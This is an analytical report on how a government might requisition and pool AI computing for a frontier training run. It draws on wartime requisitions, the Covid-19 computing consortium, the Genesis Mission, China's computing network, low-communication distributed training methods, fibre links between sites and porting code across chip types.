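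Some claims went to court anyway, but these disputes did not keep the ships out of service. The government requisitioned the *Alaskan* on 25 May 1942, and a court was still deciding in 1949 what the government owed (Leibell, 1949, *American-Hawaiian S. S. Co. v. United States*). A suit over the value of another ship, which the agency took in July 1942, came before Chief Judge Jones in 1956.

The owners of AI chips could make the same argument about scarcity. If a court excluded the 30% rise in rental prices early in 2026, 100 days on Anthropic's rented Colossus machines would cost at most $3.2 billion instead of $4.1 billion.

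Returning the property also caused trouble. After the armistice of November 1918, some people wanted the railways back in private hands at once, while others wanted Congress to write the best wartime policies into law first. The companies got their lines back on 1 March 1920, with a six-month profit guarantee, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*. An archive list at Royal Museums Greenwich shows that P&O, which owned *Canberra*, signed separate compensation agreements for three of its ships and corresponded with the Ministry of Defence about converting *Canberra* back.

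Chips lose value faster than track or ships. The government held the railways for 26 months. If it held a company's chips that long, competitors would have moved on to newer ones, so the company would have good reason to demand a fixed return date before handing its chips over.

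## What happened when governments tried to pool computers

In the best-known cases, governments pooled computers without requisitioning them. Companies, universities and public laboratories gave or sold time on their machines, and officials decided who could use it. These programmes are good evidence of how fast a state can give its users access to other people's computers, but weaker evidence about a training run, in which many machines have to work on the same task at the same time.

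### The Covid-19 consortium

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Dario Gil, then director of IBM Research, phoned the White House science office to ask how his company could help. The Department of Energy, which runs many of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and NASA soon joined the talks, according to DCD, a trade magazine about data centres. The partners quickly agreed on the principles, which were to combine their resources and give free computing time to urgent projects with scientific merit.

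The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium launched 11 days after the first talks and took about two months to get work going on a large scale. According to a timeline published by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), preliminary talks took place on 11 and 12 March 2020, President Trump announced the consortium on 22 March, and the first research proposal arrived two days later. By 15 May the consortium had 50 active projects.

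The partners first offered parts of 16 supercomputers, according to GovCIO Media's *White House, Industry Launch Supercomputing Consortium to Advance COVID-19 Research*. Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020) reported that by July they had at least 485 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second) and that Japan's Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer, had joined. The consortium eventually had 603 petaflops, 42 members and about 49,000 GPUs. Even if those GPUs had been as fast as the H100, a faster GPU released in 2022, the pool would have been about a sixth the size of Colossus 1.

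According to the White House, researchers submitted proposals through an online portal, a panel of experts assessed the public health benefit, and the consortium matched each project with computers from one of the partner institutions. It supported 114 projects. Because each project went to one partner, no job had to run across several owners' machines, so the owners did not need matching chips, common software or fast links between sites. They offered only portions of their machines, which left room for their existing users.

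The consortium was a simple arrangement, but *Pandemic Informatics*, a paper by computing researchers, describes it as an ad hoc effort that was hard to set up and run, and warns that any delay can be critical in a pandemic. NSF's list of lessons includes having a standing office to review proposals and deal with the computers' owners, with data, software and data-sharing agreements ready beforehand. Companies also needed settled rules on intellectual property before they would contribute substantially. The consortium accepted only work that researchers could publish openly, so it didn't have to protect one company's secrets on another's machines, as a frontier run would from the start.

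In October 2021 the White House published a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve. *Everywhere & Nowhere* (2024), a paper on computing for science, describes it as a way for the government to rapidly activate computers from several sectors in a national crisis. It would have worked like the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, with the agreements signed in peacetime.

### The Genesis Mission

Gil later moved to the Department of Energy, where he directs a much larger programme, the Genesis Mission. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which compares the programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order requires the department to combine its supercomputers, commercial cloud services and federal scientific data in one platform. Scientists would use the platform to train specialized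 models and automate research, so the programme does not aim at a frontier training run.

The order's deadlines provide a rare public test of how fast an American agency can organize computing that it does not entirely own.

| Deadline | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026, plus 30 days for review | List at least 20 scientific challenges | The department announced 26 challenges on 12 February |
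| 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing, storage and networks, including those of industry partners | The department does not appear to have published an inventory |
| 21 August 2026 | Demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one challenge | Research awards in July came with access to the platform for 342 organizations |

The list of challenges was on time, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). The inventory matters more for a training run, because a government cannot consolidate chips without knowing where they are. In February, Gil said his teams were on track for the coming deadlines, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). The order did not require the department to publish the inventory, so the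 lack of a public one does not prove that it was late.

The department had to rely on willing partners. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, point out that an executive order cannot by itself provide new money or legal authority. By December 2025 the department had initial agreements with 24 companies, according to the American Institute of Physics. In October 2026, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, which are prepaid rights to use a company's services. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

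These are large gifts to science, but they are small next to the cost of a frontier lab's computing. At the estimated rent for Anthropic's Colossus machines, $2.4 billion would pay for about two months, even if all of it were spent on chips. Microsoft separately offered $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*), which would pay for about one day at the same rent. Credits from several companies also buy time on separate clouds. A scientist with a small project can use whichever has room, but a lab could not combine the credits to get one large campus.

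The platform is federated, meaning each site keeps its own machines and users reach them through a common system. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) describe shared logins, access controls and allocations of computing time for the American Science Cloud, the part that connects the national laboratories. GovCIO Media reported that it brings together AI models, datasets and supercomputers for the 342 organizations. The platform took about eight months to reach that point, far longer than the Covid-19 consortium took to launch, but it offers much more than a portal for proposals.

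New hardware took longer. In October 2025 the department announced Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and its chip supplier, AMD, expected to deploy it in early 2026. By July AMD expected the first funded projects to start in October. Lux entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place on 16 November, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. The department counts Lux as a success because it came online in less than a year. That is quick for a new supercomputer, but it is a slow way to obtain chips when companies already have millions running.

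Lux is also small by the standards of frontier training. Its peak of 20 quintillion 8-bit operations a second is equal to that of about 10,000 H100s. At a fifth of that peak, the whole machine would need about nine and a half months for a run of 10^26 operations. Half of its time is for Genesis projects and the rest is for paying users and AMD's own testing, so a run using only the Genesis half would take about 19 months.

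By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Each project can proceed without waiting for the others.

### China's national computing network

China is trying to connect a far larger share of its computers, partly to use spare capacity. Startups built hundreds of large data centres under a strategy called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", but many stood idle or underused. The government then began planning a national network through which the owners could sell that capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which summarizes a Reuters report. The obstacles listed in the article are the time signals take to travel between distant sites and the data centres' mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which run different software.

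China's plans have become more detailed. An official plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set targets for 2025 that included 300 exaflops (300,000 petaflops) of total computing capacity and a limit on signal delay between the data centres of the main national hubs. In May 2025 the industry ministry promised standards and identifiers for linking different computing systems by 2026, along with national, regional and industry platforms, according to *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025) from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster.

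The standards have progressed more slowly than construction. Officials started 12 national standards projects in January 2026, including guidelines for the platform that monitors and schedules computing, and experts have since been discussing revisions to the drafts, according to *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. In August 2026, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026) still described "computing silos" with scattered resources and differing standards.

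Even so, China has connected a lot of hardware. At the end of March 2026, the country had 1.88 million petaflops of AI computing, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, and more than 80% of it was in eight hubs, according to CGTN (2026). A national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops, or about 72%. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, so the country's total is roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, close to the 2 million it would have if it owned a tenth of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

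The connected part comes to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, the size that xAI planned for Colossus 2 alone. If these machines worked as one campus, they could finish a run of 10^27 operations in about three weeks. But they are spread across many sites, and the platform's job is to find a suitable one for each task. Zhang Huawei, who manages a scheduling product at the phone company China Mobile, told China Daily (2026) that the choice of site should depend on the task's urgency, its budget and the chips it needs. Another official compared the system to a motorway, where remote surgery would use the emergency lane while training large models "can wait in line".

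Chinese officials also intend owners to sell their capacity. In June 2026 an official of the state planning commission said that market forces would play the decisive role in the network, according to China Daily. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the Chinese state steers much of the country's computing power to a group led by one company. The actual Chinese government might take control of the machines in an emergency, and its platform would help it find them, but it would still have to determine which machines could work together.

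### The US government's shortage of chips

While China has idle data centres, US security agencies cannot get enough advanced chips. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, revealed that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips for the spy agencies. As of May, Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was moving $800 million from other uses to get some capacity sooner.

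The shortage kept the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Those models needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require a lot of electricity and liquid cooling. The agencies mostly run classified AI on Amazon's cloud, in data centres that are physically separate from ordinary ones. Companies cannot quickly upgrade a commercial data centre to classified standards, so the agencies would face a significant delay even if Congress paid immediately.

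The administration found a faster solution for one agency by changing the rules. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos model, which also runs on older chips, although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A government could also save months on a training run by accepting commercial machines with extra safeguards, if it was willing to take the security risk.

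Even $9 billion would not buy the largest kind of campus. At the hardware prices Berg and Ho used for 2025, an H100's worth of computing cost about $45,000, so the full sum would buy about 200,000 H100-equivalents if none of it went on buildings, power or cooling. That is two-thirds of Colossus 1. The Pentagon requested more for the military as a whole, asking for $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing in the 2027 financial year, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*.

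OpenAI's letter to Congress came four days after the Times report and warned that new computing takes much longer to field than models take to improve. Lehane cited the report as evidence that a single round of funding would not be enough. He wanted the government's "strategic compute" to be "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". The need to refresh it weakens his comparison with the petroleum reserve. Oil keeps, but chips would need regular replacement because Nvidia typically releases a new one every year.

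The letter gives no size or cost for the reserve. OpenAI sells its models to the government, though its Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA in May. More classified capacity would give it more places to run models it might sell to the spy agencies. Still, the officials who described the shortage to the Times gave an independent account of the same delay. Lehane also wrote that the government had underinvested in such capacity, which suggests that the reserve in the 2021 blueprint had not met the need.

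### Running one job across several owners

In these programmes, governments opened access to existing computers much faster than they built new ones or agreed on standards. The Covid-19 partners launched in 11 days because they offered machines that already worked and let each owner keep running its own. A government could probably match that speed today if several cloud companies agreed to lend spare capacity. But a frontier run would need exclusive use of far more chips for weeks, so owners would have to move paying customers. The 2020 partners mostly avoided this by lending only portions of their machines.

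The consortium, the Genesis Mission and the Chinese network have not publicly reported training one model across machines with different owners, and there is no well-documented case of any other government doing so. A secret project or a small research trial may have tried it. The closest public candidate is China's Future Network Experimental Facility, a fibre network that links computing centres and research institutions in 40 cities, according to Intelligent CIO APAC's *China brings Future Network Experimental Facility into operation*. It could carry the traffic of a linked run, but a fast connection is not evidence that the machines it links have trained a model together.

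Part of the reason may be that governments had no need to try. Scientists looking for drugs or modelling a power grid have many separate projects, which run well on separate machines. The lack of a precedent is therefore only weak evidence that a linked run is impossible, but it leaves planners without a timetable to copy. They would have to rely on what companies and researchers have learned by training models across distant sites.

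A training run divided among sites is much closer to what governments have already done. A dispatch platform like China's could assign the work done outside the main campus to any sites with suitable chips. Officials would have to give model training higher priority, because the Chinese system treats it as a job that can wait.

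## Whether separate sites can train one model

No government has publicly trained one model across separate sites, but companies and researchers have pretrained models this way, mostly small ones. Their results suggest that the distance between sites matters much less than the amount of data they exchange and the capacity of the fibre between them.

### How sites share a training step

The simplest way to spread pretraining over several sites is data parallelism, which engineers already use between copies of a model within one campus. Each site processes a share of every batch of text in proportion to its computing power, and the sites average their proposed weight changes before the next step.

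To work out the average, the sites can pass data around a ring. Each site adds its own numbers to a running total from one neighbour and sends the result to the next, and the finished totals then travel round to all of them. The time this takes has two parts:

synchronization time = signal delay + (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ bandwidth

The parameters are the model's weights, and bandwidth is the number of bits the link carries per second. Light takes about 5 microseconds to cross a kilometre of glass fibre, so the signal delay over 1,000 km is about 5 milliseconds. The formula fits two sites, or a larger ring that sends data both ways round at once. A larger one-way ring has to carry more. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper, gives the factor as 2(N − 1)/N for N sites, which is 1 for two sites and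 1.75 for eight.

Signal delay rarely prevents separate sites from training one model. In 2024 Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop joining the main American data centres and assumed a delay of 110 milliseconds for each exchange of data between them. At that rate, a 300-day run would have time for 240 million exchanges, and a very large run might need about 2 million.

The delay does rule out splitting a single copy of the model between distant sites in the ordinary way. Chips that hold parts of one copy exchange results many times within each training step, and normal training software is built for delays of a few microseconds, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora*. Across 1,000 km, each message would take about a thousand times longer.

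### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sets out a detailed design for one training run across linked sites. The design places data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joins them with 4,800 km of fibre. Together the data centres would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 51,000 racks of Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly 9 million H100s. At 30% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 5×10^28 operations in 100 days.

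The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Each training step processes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, the run must average 4.8 seconds per step.

At 16 bits per parameter, the proposed changes come to 1.15 petabits. A link of 6 petabits a second would carry them in about 190 milliseconds. Signal delay around the ring adds 24 milliseconds, for a total of about 220 milliseconds. Even if every chip sat idle during the exchange, the run would last less than 5% longer.

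This network would cost about $410 million, with roughly $290 million for burying the fibre (about $53,000 per kilometre plus materials) and $120 million for network switches. That is a tiny part of the total cost, since the buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion.

But Epoch AI assumed a network built for this purpose, with enough fibre on every stretch and the same chips at every site. Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. A government merging existing campuses would not start with such a network, and Epoch AI warns that permits for building across state lines would be complicated.

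The design also depends on a very large batch. Beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch barely improves the update. Extrapolating from smaller experiments, Epoch AI concluded that a batch of 1.1 billion tokens would still be useful. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with published training details, used batches of at most 63 million. With batches of that size, the same chips would finish each step in about 0.27 seconds, not much longer than the network would need to synchronize them. Unless the chips synchronized while computing, the run would take about 180 days instead of 100.

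### The same sum with borrowed links

A government in a hurry would probably start with a smaller model and much slower links. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew when it drew up its design, has two trillion parameters. Sending a proposed 16-bit change to each parameter would take 3.2×10^13 bits. A link of 10 terabits (10^13 bits) a second would carry them in about 3 seconds, and one of 100 gigabits a second would take more than 5 minutes.

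Suppose one campus needs 10 seconds to compute each step, and two equal campuses together need 5. With a 10-terabit link and no overlap between computation and communication, the linked step takes 8.2 seconds, so doubling the number of chips cuts the training time by only 18%. With a 100-gigabit link, the two campuses together take more than 30 times as long as one alone.

Engineers can shorten the wait for the exchange by sending the changes for some layers of the model while the chips are still calculating the others. Without this overlap, the link would need about 130 terabits a second to keep the exchange to 5% of a 5-second step. In Epoch AI's design, one pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits a second each, or 51 terabits a second in each direction, so three pairs would be enough. Channels often have to run more slowly over long routes, which might raise the number to about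 six. Many long-distance cables contain far more pairs than that, and the harder task is to find unused ones on the right route and install equipment on them.

### Exchanging less often

Researchers have also found ways to manage with slow links. The best known is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and others at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. Each site starts with the same weights and then trains alone on its own text for H steps. It then compares its new weights with the ones it started from, and the sites average the differences:

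average change = (1/M) × sum over the M sites of (starting weights − new weights)

The sites use the average as a direction to move in and keep some momentum from earlier rounds, which gives a noticeably better model than simply adopting the average. Because they exchange data once every H steps, they send 1/H as much as they would by exchanging it at every step. But the copies diverge while they train alone, so averaging loses some of each site's progress.

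The table applies this to the two-trillion-parameter model. It assumes 5-second steps, a run that would take 100 days if communication were instant, and no overlap between computing and communication.

| Link speed (per second) | Time for one exchange | Length of run, exchanging every step | Length of run, exchanging every 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits | 5 min 20 s | 6,500 days | 313 days |
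| 1 terabit | 32 s | 740 days | 121 days |
| 10 terabits | 3.2 s | 164 days | 102 days |
| 130 terabits | 0.25 s | 105 days | 100 days |

Newer versions reduce the traffic further. Google's 2026 version splits the model into 24 fragments and sends one at every step while the chips carry on computing. The sites can also round each number to 4 bits. Training a model with two trillion parameters would then require sending about 3.3×10^11 bits per step, or 67 gigabits a second between two sites if steps take 5 seconds. Eight sites in a one-way ring would need about 120 gigabits a second. Large cloud companies could probably spare that much capacity on the networks they already run between data centres.

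### How well it works, and at what scale

Douillard and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters, using eight separate groups of chips. The two methods performed almost equally. For example, a model of 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 with ordinary training. After a short further round of training, the model trained with their method scored lower on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but much higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that the tests were noisy, so these later scores are weak evidence for either method.

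The same team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in different parts of the United States. According to Google's summary, Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), the groups were connected by links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The run was more than 20 times faster than ordinary synchronization over the same links, but the paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. The more useful finding is that the run was about as fast as one with all the chips in the same place.

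The largest well-documented run is bigger but used far fewer chips. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on up to 20 groups of eight Nvidia B200 chips, whose owners connected them over ordinary internet lines. Each group trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging data. The groups sent only the largest 64 changes in every block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits, which cut traffic more than 146-fold. Each group kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later exchanges. The chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

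Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6 against 84.3). LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the two models learned from different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method. The scores do show that training a model of this size can work with very heavy compression.

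Other developers report larger models. 0G, a company that sells decentralized computing, lists its DiLoCoX system at 107 billion parameters, with 357 times less communication than ordinary training. The title of Macrocosmos' post *Orion-100B* refers to distributed pretraining at the scale of a hundred billion parameters. The post also mentions a debate in which a leading researcher compared such training to "fighting gravity". Both companies are promoting their own products.

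The methods are still improving. Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 machines. Most of the machines had consumer graphics cards, and they joined and left the run as their owners pleased. The run was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s. *SPICE* (November 2026) reported that when bandwidth is tight, it is better to send a few numbers to many partners than many numbers to a few.

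All of these runs are far smaller than a frontier run. Covenant-72B took roughly 5×10^23 operations, using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 200 times less than a run of 10^26 and 20,000 times less than one of 10^28. A linked run would be easier than these projects in two ways, because it would use a few large campuses with reliable staff and the links between them would be much faster. But its model would be perhaps 30 times the size of Covenant-72B, and nobody has published evidence that the copies of the model would stay similar enough at that scale.

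Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) roughly estimates how much computing is lost to drift. It cites research by Charles and others in which going from one group of chips to eight affected quality as much as using a third less computing. If the same trend holds for fewer groups, training with two would be like losing about 12% of the computing. Google's 2026 results look better, and the gap closed as models trained on more text, but quality still fell slightly with 16 groups.

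Linking eight campuses might be worthwhile even with the larger loss, a third of their computing. On the assumptions used earlier for the size of a run, their 4 million chips would finish 10^28 operations in 72 days without any loss and in 108 days with it. A single campus of 1.4 million chips would take 207 days. Linking the campuses would therefore save time only if the arrangements took less than about 99 days.

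### Failures in a very large pool

Loosely linked sites can also keep training when one of them is interrupted, an advantage that grows with the number of chips. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, or one per chip about every 5.8 years. At the same rate, a pool of 4 million chips would have one every 46 seconds. If every chip had to stop each time, the run would hardly progress.

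In low-communication training, a fault stops only the group in which it occurs. Douillard and colleagues simulated a pool of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, a much higher rate than Meta's. Ordinary training spent 27% of its time on useful work, or 58% if it could continue with fewer chips after a fault. Training split across eight separate groups spent 88%. These figures depend on assumed failure and repair times, and the team's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

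Low-communication training may be worth using even between campuses with excellent links. It also makes delays in assembling the pool less harmful, because a campus that is not ready can join later. Google's team tested adding and removing groups during a run and, in a separate experiment, trained one model on two generations of chips.

### What companies have linked so far

Google has gone furthest in splitting the training of production models between sites. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data-centre buildings using data parallelism, and guesses that there were two to four buildings close together, perhaps on a single campus. The earlier Gemini Ultra reportedly also used more than one data centre. These runs provide little evidence about training over long distances, because links of a few kilometres are far easier to build than links across several states.

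Epoch AI reports that in May 2025 Nvidia used a similar approach over a longer link, to train a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. One exchange for a model of that size is about 5.4 terabits, which would take a little over half a second at 10 terabits a second. Nvidia also added tools for training across several data centres to its customer software, saying that demand for computing is outgrowing single facilities.

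Microsoft has built the largest announced network for training one model across separate sites, connecting its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of one site. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, described the network as "running one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware" (TechRadar, *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*).

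Microsoft's two sites are roughly 1,100 km apart, which adds about 6 milliseconds of delay each way to training steps that may last seconds. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* treats this delay as the main thing left for Microsoft to manage, which seems to overstate the problem for data parallelism.

These announcements are evidence that Microsoft has the links, and it could start a linked run on its own campuses sooner than anyone else. They are weaker evidence that linked pretraining works well, because they describe the network's purpose and not a finished model. Converge Digest lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data among the kinds of work that Microsoft can move between Fairwater sites. Much of this work could run well on separate sites without linked pretraining.

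Most companies have had little reason to practise training one model across separate sites, so a government would be asking most owners to do something new. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer a single campus for as long as they can find enough power, because every extra link can fail and makes it harder to schedule work and save the state of the run.

### How long the links would take

The time needed depends mostly on whether fibre is already in the ground. Microsoft deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for its AI network in about a year, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that some of it was new and some had belonged to the company for years. The network industry usually counts every strand in a cable separately. If Microsoft did so, its total is about a sixth of the roughly 716,000 miles that Epoch AI's design would need (240 strands over 4,800 km). Building that design from scratch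 would take years, even for a company with Microsoft's experience.

Linking two or three existing campuses would be much quicker. Engineers would first look for unlit fibre, which a company has buried but not connected to equipment. To light it, they install transmitters and receivers at both ends and check the amplifiers along the route. Long-distance fibre needs an amplifier roughly every 80 km, so a crew may have to visit about a dozen sites on a 1,000 km route.

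The optical equipment may take longer to get than the fibre. AI companies are buying the same parts for their own networks, and a rated order would only put the government at the front of the queue. The government could also take finished equipment from another project, which would delay that project.

Burying new cable is the slowest option, although it is cheap by AI standards. At Epoch AI's prices, 1,000 km would cost about $60 million. If one crew can bury a kilometre a day, 20 crews would finish in 50 days, but they would first need surveys, permits and landowners' consent. An emergency law might shorten that wait, but river and railway crossings would still need engineering work.

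The estimates below are judgements, with Microsoft's year of building as the main public benchmark. They cover only the link between sites, not trial runs of the training itself.

| Starting point | What remains to be done | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| One owner already has a dedicated network between the campuses | Clear other traffic and test at full load | 1–4 weeks |
| Ordinary company links, with low-communication training | Reserve 100–200 gigabits a second | 1–3 weeks |
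| Unlit fibre on the whole route, equipment available | Install and test | 1–3 months |
| Unlit fibre on the whole route, equipment on order | Wait for delivery, then install and test | 4–9 months |
| Unlit fibre on most of the route, a gap of a few kilometres | Get local permits and dig, then install and test | 3–9 months |
| No usable fibre | Survey, get permits, dig and install | 1–3 years |

Merging campuses of 1.4 million chips each could save at most about three weeks on a training run of 10^27 operations, so even the quickest work on unlit fibre would take longer than the time it saved. For a run of 10^28 operations, spending one to three months connecting the campuses might be worthwhile, but waiting nine months for equipment would not.

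Low-communication training avoids most of this wait, but it might perform worse than expected at a new scale. The government would have to spend time testing it on smaller models first, though engineers could light fibre during the tests. The sites could then exchange data more often as new network capacity became available, so the government would not have to choose one approach at the start.

### When slow links are enough

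A divided run avoids most of the problem because one campus does the pretraining and the other sites can work from a slightly old copy of the model. In the reinforcement learning Epoch AI describes, the machines attempting the tasks are often two to five versions behind the newest weights.

A divided run needs only modest bandwidth between sites. Sending a two-trillion-parameter model to another site takes just over 5 minutes at 100 gigabits a second, and the site can keep working with the old version while the new one arrives. If 100,000 chips there each generated 1,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the site would send back 3.2 gigabits a second. A 100-gigabit link is therefore more than enough for a divided run, though it would be too slow for ordinary pretraining across two campuses.

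Developers have already tried training one model across separate sites on a small scale. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, the company Prime Intellect had more than 800 scattered machines attempt training tasks. These machines supplied four times as much computing power as the ones that updated the model's weights, according to Epoch AI.

A divided run cannot pretrain faster than its main campus can. Its value depends on how a lab splits its computing between the stages, which leading labs do not publish. If pretraining accounted for half of a 10^28 run, a campus of 1.4 million chips would finish its part in about 104 days. Eight linked campuses that lost a third of the capacity of their 4 million chips would need about 108 days for the whole run, so linking them would save no time. If pretraining accounted for 90%, the single campus would need 186 days, and a government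 with suitable fibre already in place would have a reason to link it to others.

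## Getting different chips and clusters to run the same training code

Fast links help little if the machines at each end cannot run the same training program efficiently. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses together, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. One campus, Colossus 1, was more than ten miles from the other two, and engineers ran into delays on an ageing network, as Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) also reports. Colossus 1 held several generations of Nvidia chip, while the newer sites were mostly uniform. SpaceX decided it would earn more by renting out Colossus 1 than by fixing it.

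Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, gave a simpler reason in a post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, writing that training had already moved to Colossus 2. Both accounts may be true. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the trouble lay in the network equipment and the mix of chips, since ten miles of fibre adds almost no delay. A government linking different companies' campuses could face both problems.

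### Why chips are not interchangeable

H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, so counting chips this way hides their other differences. Most frontier training in the United States uses Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The table compares four common chip models, using their makers' published specifications.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips in one fast local group | Main software |
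|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 8 | CUDA |
| Nvidia GB200 | about 186 GB | 72 | CUDA |
| Google TPU, seventh generation | 192 GB | up to 9,216 | XLA |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 96 GB | 16 or 64 | Neuron |

Code written for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, does not run on TPUs or Trainium. Most researchers write in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which hides many of the differences between chips. But frontier labs also write a lot of code below the framework to make training faster, and engineers must rewrite that code for each chip family.

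Memory and local networks affect how engineers divide a model. A trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which would fill 25 H100s, and training needs several times more memory than that. Only eight H100s share a fast local network, so some intermediate results would have to cross the slower network between servers. The same weights fit on 11 GB200 chips in one rack, so a division of the model that works well there can run badly on H100s.

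Labs also save memory and time by storing numbers in fewer bits, but not all chips support the same formats. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200, has fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks. Even chips that support the same format may round numbers or order their sums differently, so different chip families rarely produce exactly the same result. Most of these differences are harmless, but they make real errors harder to spot.

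The choice of lab therefore limits which campuses a government could use quickly. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It could probably train at an Nvidia campus, Google's TPU sites or another Trainium site without porting its code to a new type of chip. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2025 fleet includes only Nvidia chips. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon but may have less experience of training on their chips.

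### What porting involves

Porting a program means making it work on a different kind of chip. It starts with the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. XLA, Google's compiler, plans much of the calculation before the program runs, so engineers often have to rewrite code in which the size of the data changes from step to step. If the compiler can't handle an operation, engineers have to write the instructions by hand.

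A program that compiles may still be slow, so engineers tune its kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A few kernels account for most of the running time, and the fastest versions closely match the chip's memory and arithmetic units. If these kernels ran at half their possible speed, a 100-day run could take nearly 200 days.

Engineers also have to decide again which layers, or parts of layers, go on which chips, and schedule the data exchanges so that chips wait as little as possible. A good plan for groups of eight chips is rarely the best one for groups of 72, or for a TPU system in which each chip connects directly to six neighbours.

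Finally, engineers load the same weights on both systems, feed in the same text and compare the outputs layer by layer. They then train small models on each system and check that the loss falls at the same rate. These checks matter because a faulty port can run for weeks while producing a slightly worse model.

Anthropic found a fault caused by mixed number precision while serving Claude on TPUs in August 2025. By its account, some of the code that chose the next word used 16-bit numbers, while the compiler had moved other parts to 32 bits. The parts sometimes identified different words as the most likely, and the system dropped the one that actually was. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated code, and Anthropic took more than a week to undo the change that had exposed it.

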